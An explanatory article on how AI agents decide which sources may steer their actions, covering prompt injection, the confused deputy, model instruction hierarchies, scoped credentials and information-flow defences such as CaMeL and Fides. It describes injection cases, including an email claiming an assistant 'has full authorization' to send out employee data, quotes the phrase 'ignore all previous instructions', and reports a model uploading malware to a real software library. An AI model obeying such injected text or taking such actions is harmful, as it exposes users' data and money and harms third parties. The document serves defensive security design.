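# How AI agents decide which sources they may act on: explicit authorisation and inferred trust

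## What does it mean for an AI agent to act on a source?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do next and other software carries out the action, such as opening a file, searching the web, sending an email or making a payment. Much of what the agent reads as it works comes from people and systems other than the person who gave it the task. A source is anything whose text or data reaches the agent, whether a person, a file, a web page, a tool or another agent. A principal is a party whose instructions the agent ought to follow. The user is normally one principal, and the organisation that runs the agent is often another.

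An agent acts on a source when the source's text changes what the agent does. This happens constantly and is usually intended, since an agent that ignored the web pages it opened would be useless. But a page that contains the price a user asked for may also contain an instruction to send a file somewhere, which the user did not ask for. Either can change what the agent does, and both reach the model as text.

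### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex, an agent that writes software, works. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. It converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model produces more tokens, which the program turns back into text. The text is either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it is a request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the updated prompt to the model. The turn ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another request. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and the next turn starts with the earlier messages and tool calls still in the prompt.

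The model writes a request, and ordinary software carries it out. Because the model can't access a file or a bank account directly, another component can inspect the request and refuse it before anything happens. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) base their whole review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, on this separation between request and execution. In their view, a model's decision to call a tool is only an input to the authorisation decision.

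The loop also keeps tool results in the prompt, so a sentence from a web page read at step three can still affect an unrelated action at step forty. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of research on agents' permissions, Zhou and Zhang (2026) worry that this kind of compression can merge a fact from one source with an approval from another, so that nobody can tell who approved what.

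### Why instructions and data arrive mixed

Codex gives every item in its initial prompt a role. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. AI developers publish such rankings to settle conflicts between sources, but one role can cover several sources. Codex uses the "user" role for what the user typed, standing instructions that it collects from several places, and a description of the folder it is working in.

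The labels are also part of the text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's input as one continuous stream of tokens, with tags that divide it into roles. The paper explains that a tool tag means the model should take the content into account but never obey it. The model has to learn this intended meaning, and nothing in the stream enforces it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a software library that runs such models, makes the underlying point that a model continues a sequence of tokens whether or not it has been trained for chat.

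In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form that expects, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the value so that the database never interprets the value as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it. The model has no internal division between instructions and data and only predicts the next token, and he thinks it quite possible that no complete fix will ever exist. Even if he is right, only tests can show how often a given model confuses the two in practice.

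### Authentication, authorisation, authority and trust

Authentication establishes who sent a message or made a request, while authorisation determines whether policy allows a particular action. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the two because they can fail separately, as when an agent holds a valid credential but lacks permission for the action it is about to take. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example in which an employee logs in properly and asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it needs that access for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, the employee gets information that no policy allowed them to have, even though authentication worked correctly.

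Authority is the right to determine what the agent does. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, distinguishes authority from capability, which is what a system is able to do, and from accuracy, since a system can flawlessly perform a task it had no right to perform. The draft also states that no automated system generates its own authority, so an agent has only what a principal gave it. A grant is the stated permission that gives an agent this limited authority under set conditions, for example to pay certain invoices, up to a certain sum, before a certain date.

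Trust is a judgement that a source is fit to act on. It is separate from authority, and a source can have either without the other. A weather service may always be accurate and still have no authority to cancel a flight. A manager with full authority over a budget can be badly wrong about a supplier's bank account. People confuse trust with authority without noticing. For example, they might conclude that an agent may do what an email asks because it really came from the supplier and the supplier has always been honest. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires a grant that gives the supplier some authority over what the agent does.

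### What a source may do

Within a task, a source may supply facts (such as figures for a summary), settle a choice that a grant leaves open, or extend the grant. Zhou and Zhang use an example to distinguish the last two. A user's grant allows an agent to send a report to the contact at a partner firm. A trusted directory identifies that contact as Alice, but a document the agent has retrieved contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well. The directory identifies a recipient the user has already permitted, so it only needs to be good evidence. Sending the report to Bob would be a new disclosure, which only a party with the right to widen the grant can approve. A grant may also provide for adaptation in advance, for instance by letting the agent take instructions from a manager's task list if they fall within a fixed set of actions.

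A source can supply very little text and still determine what an agent does. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft may leave the organisation and accepts only yes or no. A one-word answer leaves little room for an injected command, but it decides whether confidential data goes out. Restricting the answer's format doesn't show that the source had the right to give it.

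This is harder to apply than the Alice and Bob example suggests, because it depends on knowing what the grant leaves open, and people rarely say. Surapani and colleagues point out that someone who writes "summarize and send the report" has stated a goal without listing the permitted operations, recipients or time limits, so the model fills these in. The line between supplying a fact and settling a choice is also blurry, because any useful fact affects what the agent does. One workable test is where the value ends up. An address that appears in a summary is information, but if the agent puts the same address in the recipient field of an outgoing message, the address has settled who gets the message.

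### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In prompt injection, someone tries to get this kind of influence without any right to it, by placing text in material an agent reads to make it do something its principals did not ask for. (Ye and colleagues use the term more widely, to include a chat user who imitates the system's own instructions.) OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email from a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported. The email reads like a routine follow-up about a restructuring. After a short list of action items, the sender falsely claims that the reader's assistant "has full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles, then asks the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for thorough research on that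 day's emails.

The pattern is much older than language models. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code for the machine, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. A user learned the name of the billing file and chose it for the output. Because the compiler had permission to write to files in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

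It is hard to say which part was at fault. The compiler could not refuse every file in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access there, and checking for the billing file by name would have protected only one of several sensitive files. The code was correct until the engineers added the licence. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the person who ran it and its licence, and it had no way to specify which it was using for which file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a capability for the destination file, so a user with no right to the billing file could not have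 the compiler write to it.

An AI agent can be misused in the same way as Hardy's compiler. Suppose the agent has authority over a payment system, and text from an outsider leads it to use that authority for the outsider's purpose. The payment system checks only the agent's credentials, so it detects nothing wrong. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts it this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Hardy's complaint about names also applies. An account number in an email designates where money should go, but the authority to send it comes from the agent's standing permission, so the sender never has to show a right to redirect anything.

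Surapani and colleagues list three ways in which the likeness is imperfect: a model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt; authority is spread across users, operators, several agents and outside services; and the hostile request is buried in a document, whereas Hardy's user made it openly. *Silent Egress* (2026) places the ambiguity in what the principal intended, whereas in the older cases it lies in which principal the deputy serves. The salary query is closer to the Tymshare incident than an injected email is, because the person who overreached in the query and in the incident had also invoked the program, which the email's author never did.

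The most important difference is that an agent relies on a probabilistic model, which makes capabilities a weaker remedy. Hardy's compiler had a fixed piece of code for each kind of output, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. An agent's model has to work out from mixed text what each action is for, every time. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit the damage, since they cannot remove the confusion. That seems right about the model, but capabilities are still useful, because an agent without the capability to pay a new account cannot pay one even if an email has misled it.

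### Two ways to decide

Under explicit authorisation, an agent acts only on sources that a party with authority has named, within the limits that party stated. The authorisation may be a policy file, a signed credential or a plain sentence from the user. Surapani and colleagues favour this approach, provided the grant is narrow as well as explicit. It goes with Bucci and Lu's rule that a system should decline to act if it cannot establish that the action is authorised. Explicit authorisation is attractive because an outsider can compare what the agent did with what the grant allowed. But somebody has to write the grant before the work starts, when, as Zhou and Zhang note, the plan is often incomplete because the agent discovers what it needs by looking.

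Under inferred trust, an agent judges that it may act on a source from the source's context, appearance or past behaviour, without explicit authorisation. For example, it may find an instruction file in a project and assume that the user wants it to comply, which is a case of implicit delegation. Human assistants routinely work this way. Bucci and Lu doubt that machines can, because human delegates interpret ambiguity, ask questions or refuse, while automated systems act as far as their rules permit. That describes conventional software better than it describes a language model, which does interpret vague requests and can ask about them. Whether it does so reliably enough to control a company's money is a separate question. An attacker can also imitate the context and appearance that the agent relies on, and can build up a good record over time.

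### A purchasing agent and five sources

Suppose a company has a purchasing agent that can read its mail, invoice records and internal wiki, and can make payments. Near the end of the month, a manager tells the agent to pay that month's approved supplier invoices. While doing this, the agent comes across five sources.

- The manager's message is the grant, and a short one. It does not mention who must have approved an invoice, which account each payment should go to, or what to do if a supplier's details have changed. How much did the manager leave open, and who may fill it in?
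- The supplier register is the company's own record of suppliers and their bank accounts. May it settle where each payment goes, although the manager never referred to it? Does the answer change if nobody has checked an entry for three years?
- An email from a supplier gives new bank details. It comes from the usual address, quotes the right invoice number and asks for this month's payment to go to the new account. Is that a fact about the supplier, a choice the supplier may settle, or a request to extend the grant?
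- A wiki page on payment procedure tells whoever pays the invoices to send a copy of each payment record to a shared mailbox. Any employee can edit the page. May the agent follow it as though the manager had pointed to it?
- A message from another agent, which handles deliveries, reports that one outstanding invoice now has approval and should go out today. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) warns that agents may accept such messages without verifying the sender's authority, so that a compromised agent with few permissions can steer one with many. May this message establish that the invoice has approval, and if it may not, what could?

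## How are authorised sources listed?

An organisation can list authorised sources in text that the model reads, or in the settings of the software that carries out the model's requests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that include such lists, and train their models to follow them. The entries are mostly roles in a conversation, because a developer can't know in advance which people, files or websites an agent will come across.

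### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, sorts instructions into levels. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one at the higher level.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nothing |
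| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Root |
| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model, plus some defaults in the Spec | Root and system |
| User | Whoever uses the application, plus some defaults in the Spec | Any level above |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec, such as those on style | Any level above, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool outputs, quoted text, attached files, images, the model's own earlier messages | Does not apply: the model should ignore instructions here unless a higher level delegates |

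To apply the levels, the model first gathers candidate instructions from the Spec and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. Each instruction takes its level from the section or message that contains it. The model then drops any that conflict with a higher level, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that look like a mistake. Text from a tool isn't a candidate, so if a web page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the model leaves them out of this comparison.

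The application assigns each message its role, and the model can't change that role. In effect, the levels rank channels, so a person's authority depends on the channel their words arrive through. If a developer pastes a supplier's email into a user message without marking it off, the email has the user's authority. OpenAI advises developers to put such text in a labelled block. If they haven't, it asks the model to judge as best it can where the pasted text begins and ends.

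A higher level can delegate some of its authority to text that has none. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer of a customer service assistant for a company called Acme includes a customer's preferences in quotation marks and tells the model to use them for style but ignore anything that would affect substance. The preferences include thanking the customer for shopping at Acme and granting any shipping discount the customer wants. When the customer asks for free shipping, the model should refuse, then thank them for shopping at Acme. OpenAI also counts a refusal without the thanks as a violation.

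Users can delegate as well. In another example, an employee asks the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page, which an attacker has altered so that it tells readers to turn off two-factor authentication. The delegation is explicit, yet OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask whether these are the instructions the user meant. Naming a page doesn't authorise whatever the page may later contain. The wiki page that the purchasing agent found has a weaker claim still, since the manager never mentioned it. (OpenAI also allows for some implicit delegation.)

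For longer tasks, OpenAI says the model and the user should agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers the sub-goals the model may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must stop and ask. The suggested record has fields for permitted tools, latest time, maximum cost, constraints on tools and any further details. Only the original user or developer can widen the scope. If the model hands work to other agents, it must make sure they keep to the same scope and obey any later change or order to stop.

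OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list new guidance on teenagers, unsupported premises and the limits of the model's capabilities, along with a few small changes, but no change to the levels.

### Anthropic's principals

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the Claude models, names three types of principal: Anthropic, operators (who build products on Claude) and users. Claude should usually trust them in that order, but an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses trust. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, so a developer who is the only user of their own app is both. Operators may give users as much trust as they have themselves, but no more.

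Everything else that reaches Claude comes from a non-principal, which may be another person in the conversation, another AI agent, or a "conversational input" such as a document, search result or tool result. Claude should treat instructions in conversational inputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't carry them out directly, but should take their presence into account when deciding how to act on its principals' guidance. For the purchasing agent, the supplier's email would be evidence that somebody wants the bank details changed, which is a good reason to tell the manager.

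Claude may also direct other copies of itself, known as subagents. Anthropic treats the directing copy as the subagents' operator or user, which gives its instructions authority over them. The subagents' outputs return to the directing copy as conversational inputs, which have no such authority.

These rules also apply to approvals that one agent relays to another. If the purchasing agent is Claude, it should treat the deliveries agent's message about the invoice only as a claim that an approval exists, and it would still have to find the approval itself. Similarly, Anthropic says Claude should be wary of giving more than user-level trust to unverified text in a user's message that is presented as coming from the operator or Anthropic. Claude can be less wary if the text is a request for more caution, because it would accept that request from a user anyway. By the same reasoning, the deliveries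 agent's message might be enough to hold back a payment, but not to authorise one. OpenAI's rule on scope has much the same result, because only the original user or developer can widen the scope, and a message from another agent can't.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ on how much to rely on rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that explicit policies make behaviour more predictable, and that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and act more independently. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgement, but accepts that rules make most sense where errors would do serious harm, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. A change to a supplier's bank details meets all three conditions, so a rule would be suitable even on Anthropic's view.

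Neither company claims that its models follow its document reliably. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and partly because a model may learn the right outputs for unintended reasons. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, would not say that Claude follows its constitution 100 percent of the time. A rule about real systems also gives little protection if the model mistakes a real system for a simulated one. In a case the article recounts, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model wrongly concluded that it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library.

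### Lists that software enforces

A model only requests actions, so other software can enforce a list even if the model doesn't follow it. The simplest kind is an allowlist, a set of permitted values that excludes everything else. A company might allow its purchasing agent four tools, let its browser open only pages belonging to the company or its bank, and accept mail only from addresses in the supplier register. When the model requests a tool call, a program checks the tool's name, and perhaps its arguments, against the list before the call runs. Zhou and Zhang cover several research systems that enforce such limits at different points. Progent checks conditions on each tool call and requires approval to expand the policy, while ceLLMate intercepts a browser's requests to websites.

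People can easily assume that an entry permits more than it does. A permitted website may carry text by strangers, such as reviews or comments. The supplier's email would pass a check on senders because it comes from the usual address, but passing means only that the agent may read it. A company that keeps one list of "trusted senders" can easily end up using it to decide where money goes.

Names are also easy to copy, and an honest provider can change a tool after a company has approved it. Under ETDI, a proposal that Zhou and Zhang describe, providers sign versioned definitions of their tools, including the permissions each tool needs. The signature shows which provider issued a definition, but not whether the definition is accurate. The version shows when the definition has changed, so the agent's software can refuse a tool that no longer matches the approved version.

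When a request comes from an agent, the recipient also needs to know whom the agent is acting for. South and colleagues proposed in 2025 that credentials should link users, agents and permission scopes through identity protocols. With such a credential, a bank could check which agent was asking for a payment, which manager it represented and whether that manager had allowed it to make payments. SAGA, another design in the survey, separates permission to contact an agent from authorisation of the sender's request. The deliveries agent could therefore be allowed to message the purchasing agent but not to have an invoice paid.

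The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an emerging industry standard for connecting agents to tools, bases its authorisation on OAuth 2.1. When a user approves an application's access to a service, the application receives a token to present with each request. The token carries scopes, which are labels such as "read invoices" or "make payments". Zhou and Zhang call MCP's scopes coarse-grained, in contrast to research designs that tie authority to particular operations. A "make payments" scope, for example, doesn't identify a payee.

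An agent that passes work on could hand over its own token, but the second agent would then have all of the first agent's authority. Some designs avoid this with tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen. One of them, CAPMAS, uses a format called macaroons, which works as follows:

1. The issuer has a secret key K and computes a signature s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). HMAC is a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse.
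2. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction c₁, such as "only this supplier", and compute a new signature s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). They pass on the identifier, c₁ and s₁, and keep s₀ to themselves.
3. The recipient can add further restrictions in the same way. It can't remove c₁, because it would have to recover s₀ from s₁.
4. The issuer knows K, so it can recompute the chain and confirm that every restriction is still there.

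This protects the restrictions people have added, but it doesn't ensure they chose the right ones, and a token may have been too wide from the start even if nobody can widen it later. CAPMAS selects the initial scope by how well its meaning matches the task, and Zhou and Zhang note that this kind of selection may depend on a model.

Credentials can also stay out of the agent's reach. In a design called SUDP, a custodian holds them, the user approves a standardised description of one operation, and the custodian carries it out. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Duet, an agent that works through users' connected accounts while they are away. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), a separate service adds the sign-in tokens when Duet makes a request to a connected app. Duet asks for approval on a card that shows the action,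 its destination and its content. The card sits outside the model, so nothing the agent reads can be used to approve the action. For payments, the list of authorised sources contains only the user, who must approve each payment through the card. Moving money between bank accounts is prohibited even if the user approves.

### A grant for the purchasing agent

The manager's message told the agent to pay the month's approved supplier invoices, but it left out most of the details a grant can include. The middle column of this table shows what a full version might look like, with invented names and figures. The right-hand column shows a narrower grant that the purchasing agent gives to a second agent, which only sends payments.

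| Field | Purchasing agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The purchasing agent, for the manager | The payment agent, for the manager, through the purchasing agent |
| Action | Pay each invoice in full, once | Pay one invoice in full, once |
| Resource | The company's operating account; October's invoices | The same account; invoice 1047 |
| Payee | Any supplier in the register, at the bank account recorded there | Harlow Packaging, at the bank account recorded in the register |
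| Limit | £10,000 per invoice, £40,000 in total | £2,300 |
| Expiry | 6 pm on 30 October | 6 pm on 28 October |
| Approver of invoices | The finance director, in the invoice record | The finance director, in the invoice record |

This grant settles most of the questions about the five sources. The agent can take payment details from the supplier register, because the payee field names it. It can't take them from the supplier's email, so the new bank details have to be added to the register through the company's own process before the agent can use them. The deliveries agent isn't the approver, so the purchasing agent has to look for the approval in the invoice record. Copying payment records to a shared mailbox isn't a permitted action, so the agent should ignore the wiki page, even if the company does want the copies. The grant also allows the agent to use a register entry that nobody has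 checked for three years, because no field covers the age of an entry.

The payment agent's grant is valid only if it permits no payment outside the purchasing agent's grant. Most fields are easy to compare. For example, invoice 1047 is one of the October invoices, and 28 October is before 30 October. Both grants must also name the finance director as approver. Without that condition, the payment agent could pay invoices the director never approved. If the purchasing agent could name itself as approver, it would pass on authority it never had.

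The total limit is harder to preserve. Suppose the purchasing agent gives two payment agents £30,000 each. Each amount is within the £40,000 limit, but together the agents can spend £60,000. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two others, each allowed to buy one. Their remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before spending it. Checking how much remains and reserving it must be one indivisible step, or two agents could both reserve the last of the money.

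Retries can break the limit too. If the bank doesn't answer, the first payment may or may not have gone through. A fixed identifier lets the bank recognise a repeated request, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to the delay by splitting the request or switching tools. The new attempt then lacks the identifier.

### A credential that drops the payee

Suppose the company's policy system records the grant correctly and then requests a credential from the bank. The bank offers only a "make payments" scope with a ceiling, so the credential includes the £10,000 limit but not the payee. The purchasing agent reads the supplier's email and asks for a payment to the new account. The bank finds the credential genuine, current and sufficient, and pays. Both the policy system and the bank followed their rules. Zhou and Zhang's own example is a grant to send a summary to Alice, which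 a system turns into a general permission to send mail.

They express what went wrong as a condition that the implementation has to meet:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls would allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's own terms, for instance from "£2,300 to account 12345678" to "invoice 1047, paid to an account outside the register". ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy allows. The condition holds if every effect the controls would allow, once translated, is in ⟦P⟧.

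The bank's credential doesn't meet the condition, because the controls would allow a payment to an account outside the register. This is true whether or not the supplier's email ever arrives, because the condition covers everything the agent could do with the credential. A company can therefore find the fault by comparing the credential with the grant, without waiting for an attack. Controls that are too strict still meet the condition, but they prevent some useful work.

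Software can check the condition mechanically, but only under assumptions that seem demanding. Zhou and Zhang require the policy and the descriptions of each tool's effects to be in a restricted logical language in which a program can always decide whether the condition holds. The translation must include every resource that a call could reach, and the agent must be unable to bypass the checks. For a monthly total, the sets must contain whole payment histories. Even then, the condition takes P as given, so a perfect implementation would still pay the wrong payee if the manager had approved it.

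The company could ask the bank to check payees, or it could put its own program between the agent and the bank. The program would hold the credential and refuse any payment to an account outside the register. This option needs no cooperation from the bank, but it works only if the agent can't reach the bank by another route.

### A permitted command with an unpermitted effect

A list can also fail when every entry is what the company intended, because a command's effect can depend on more than its name. Agents that write software often work in a shell, a text interface to the operating system, and a user may let the agent run a few harmless commands without asking. Many commands take settings from their surroundings, such as which program to use for displaying text. If injected text leads the agent to change such a setting first, a command on the list can pass the name check and still start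 a program that isn't on the list. CVE-2026-22708, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, belongs to this general class.

The same gap can open without an attack on the agent. Zhou and Zhang consider a tool that begins to forward data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. Any grant that named the tool now allows a disclosure that nobody approved. Signed definitions would help if the provider issued a new version that declared the change, but not if the provider changed only the program behind the definition.

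The survey proposes an "effect contract" for each operation. The contract would list the resources the operation may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make to other systems. A program would compare the contract with the grant before each call. The program may block permitted work if the contract lists effects the tool can't produce, and it may miss unauthorised effects if the contract omits some that the tool can produce. Somebody also has to update the contract whenever the tool changes.

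Controls that sit closer to the effect depend less on names. AgentBound confines the processes that run MCP tools. ZTAC works out which object a request will reach before it allows the request, then checks at the moment of use that the request reaches that object. If a process can't send data to an outside server, it makes no difference which command tried. But these controls may lack the information that a particular decision needs. At the level of network traffic, a payment to a supplier and a payment to a thief can both be messages to the same bank, so the payee check has to happen where software can read the payee. (Tracking data after the agent has read it is a further method, and it needs machinery of its own.)

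### Grants in stages

Often nobody can write such a list in advance. The purchasing agent can't know which suppliers have sent bills, or that one has changed banks, until it opens the invoices. Whoever writes the grant will leave out sources the agent turns out to need or, to avoid being asked again, will include far too many.

Zhou and Zhang propose authorising in stages. The user first permits limited exploration. The agent then uses what it has found to look for a plan that needs only the permissions it already has, and makes a separate request if it needs more. In their notation, it looks for a plan π in Π_q(g), the set of plans that achieve goal g to at least quality q, such that A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the agent has.

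The agent has to compare plans before it asks for permissions. If it picks a plan first and then requests whatever that plan needs, every permission may be necessary for the plan but not for the task. In the survey's example, an agent could write a report from approved records on a local machine or send a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. A user who sees only the request for the outside service can't tell that the task didn't require it.

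In the first stage, the purchasing agent could read the mail, the invoice records and the register, but not pay anyone. It might report that of 31 invoices, 28 have approval and match the register, two lack approval, and one comes from the supplier with new bank details. The manager can authorise the 28 in a single decision. The finance director looks at the two without approval, and someone phones the supplier on a number the company already had. Nobody has to list 28 suppliers in advance, and the agent flags the changed account before any money moves. OpenAI gives a similar example in which a user asks the model to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model proposes the flights, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks the user to confirm.

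Some research systems have software write part of the list instead. Conseca, for example, derives policies from context that someone has designated as trusted. This reduces the work of listing sources, but the software has to infer what to allow when it writes the policy. The policy is an explicit authorisation only if the user reads and approves it, because otherwise the software is strictly enforcing a guess about what the user wanted.

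Stages answer the objection best when an agent can find out most of what it needs before it does anything consequential. If it learns what each step requires only after finishing the one before, it has to make more requests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic, in remarks quoted by Help Net Security, warn that people who see too many start to approve them automatically. Exploration is also risky because the agent may read text written by an attacker before it writes the request that the manager sees. An injected sentence could lead it to list the changed account among the 28 routine payments. The program that displays the request should therefore take each account number from the payment itself, compare it with the register and mark any that differ.

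## How can software stop unauthorised sources from steering an action?

A program can stop a payment to the wrong account by checking the account number against the company's supplier register, which lists the correct ones. Many other arguments, such as the text of a reply or the file to attach, have no list of correct values. For those, the software has to track where a value came from, even after the agent has copied, summarised or combined it. Information-flow control does this by attaching a label to each piece of data and carrying the label through every later step. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the method to work by Denning in 1976 and describes how researchers now use it to check agents' tool calls.

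### Integrity labels

An integrity label is a mark on a value that indicates how far the agent may rely on the value's origin. The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and ranks trusted higher. If a value y derives from x₁, …, xₙ, it takes the lowest label among them:

ℓ(y) = min(ℓ(x₁), …, ℓ(xₙ))

A call to a tool t then runs only if

ℓ(t) ≥ r(t), and ℓ(aᵢ) ≥ r(aᵢ) for every protected argument aᵢ

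Here ℓ(t) is the label on the decision to make the call, and r is the level the policy requires. The decision needs its own condition because a call can do harm even if all its arguments are right. For example, an email might cause an agent to pay the correct supplier twice.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how data gets its labels and how those labels spread. Code wrapped around each tool labels the data the tool returns, and messages from the user and developer normally count as trusted. Any part of the model's prompt may have influenced its output, and the software can't tell which parts did, so the output gets the label of the least trusted item in the prompt.

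A label can also list everyone who could have written a value. When software combines two values, the result's label lists the possible writers of both. In the purchasing agent's company, the wiki page's label would list every employee, while the supplier register's might list only the finance team. A policy could then reject any account number that someone outside the finance team could have written.

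Confidentiality labels work in the opposite direction. They list who may read a value, and a value made by combining others may go only to people who may read all of them. If only finance staff may read payment records, this check would stop the agent from copying them to a shared mailbox that other employees can open, even if the wiki page contains an instruction to do so.

### The supplier's new bank account

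Suppose the email about new bank details comes from Harlow Packaging, which the company owes £2,300 on invoice 1047. The payment tool takes an account number, an amount, an invoice number and a note. The policy protects the first three and lets the note contain untrusted text.

If the agent takes the account number from the register, the number is labelled trusted and the payment can go ahead, but a number taken from the email is labelled untrusted and the check stops the payment. The check uses only the labels, so a more convincing email makes no difference. Copying the number into a spreadsheet first doesn't change the result, because the copy keeps the original's label.

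Harlow may really have changed banks, so the company needs a way to raise the integrity label on the new account number. An endorsement is an authorised decision to let a lower-integrity value influence a protected action. The finance officer phones Harlow on a number the company already had, confirms the new account and enters it in the register, where the agent can use it. The officer has endorsed only that account number for that supplier, and the rest of the email remains untrusted. If the email also claims that the officer has approved a larger amount, that claim is untrusted too and does not count as an endorsement.

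The software can check that the officer made the endorsement, but not whether the officer had a good reason. If the officer phones the number printed in the email, a thief may answer, and the software will still treat the account as trusted.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Labels can block too much in an ordinary agent loop. Once the agent has read one supplier's email, its prompt contains untrusted text, so every later decision is untrusted and the check blocks routine payments too. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern to avoid this. One model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools.

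CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this pattern. Zhou and Zhang describe its main parts as a planner kept apart from data processing and an interpreter that tracks how values depend on one another. For the purchasing agent, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The planning model receives the manager's request and writes a program. The program fetches October's invoices, keeps those the finance director has approved, looks up each supplier's account in the register and pays. At this point no model has read an email or an invoice.
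2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, such as the invoice number in an email, the quarantined model reads the text and returns a value.
4. The interpreter records which earlier values each new value depends on.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter uses this record to check the call against the policy.

An instruction hidden in an email can't add a payment to the program, because the program was finished before any model read the email. This protection doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack. The email can still corrupt a value, for instance by causing the quarantined model to return the wrong invoice number. The check in step 5 stops such a value from reaching a protected argument, but it may still end up in a summary or a note.

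Zhou and Zhang also describe multi-CaMeL, which extends the separation to several agents. Agents send each other trusted instructions in one channel and data from tools in another, and the data stays out of the receiving planner's instructions. The deliveries agent could then pass on what it had read about an invoice without that text becoming an instruction to pay.

### Fides: labels in the agent loop

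Costa and colleagues' own system, Fides, keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time and can adjust as results come in. It works as follows:

1. A tool returns data with a label on each field. An email might have a trusted date and an untrusted body.
2. Fides compares each label with the label of the conversation so far. If a field would lower the conversation's label, Fides stores the content elsewhere and puts a variable name, such as "#read_emails_0", in the prompt.
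3. The model can use the variable name as an argument in a later call. Fides substitutes the real content, along with its label, and checks the call before running it.
4. If the model needs something from inside the variable, it can send a question to a quarantined model. The answer goes into another variable.
5. The model can also open a variable and read it. The conversation then takes the lower label, and the check blocks later calls that require a trusted decision.

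The purchasing agent could therefore forward Harlow's email to the manager without its main model reading it. The model chooses the tool and the recipient while the conversation is still trusted, and the policy allows untrusted text in the body of a message.

Sometimes the next step depends on what the hidden text contains. In Costa and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. Fides has the quarantined model answer yes or no, then shows the planner only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting's details into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool. The policy can endorse an untrusted yes or no in advance, even where it would reject untrusted text, because one bit can't contain an injected instruction.

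Software can reasonably let an unauthorised source answer a yes-or-no question when either answer would lead to something harmless. For example, a supplier's email may determine whether the manager gets a warning about changed bank details, but it shouldn't determine whether an invoice has approval. Even so, twenty yes-or-no answers from the same document can select among about a million sequences of actions, so a policy that limits each answer separately may still give the document a good deal of control.

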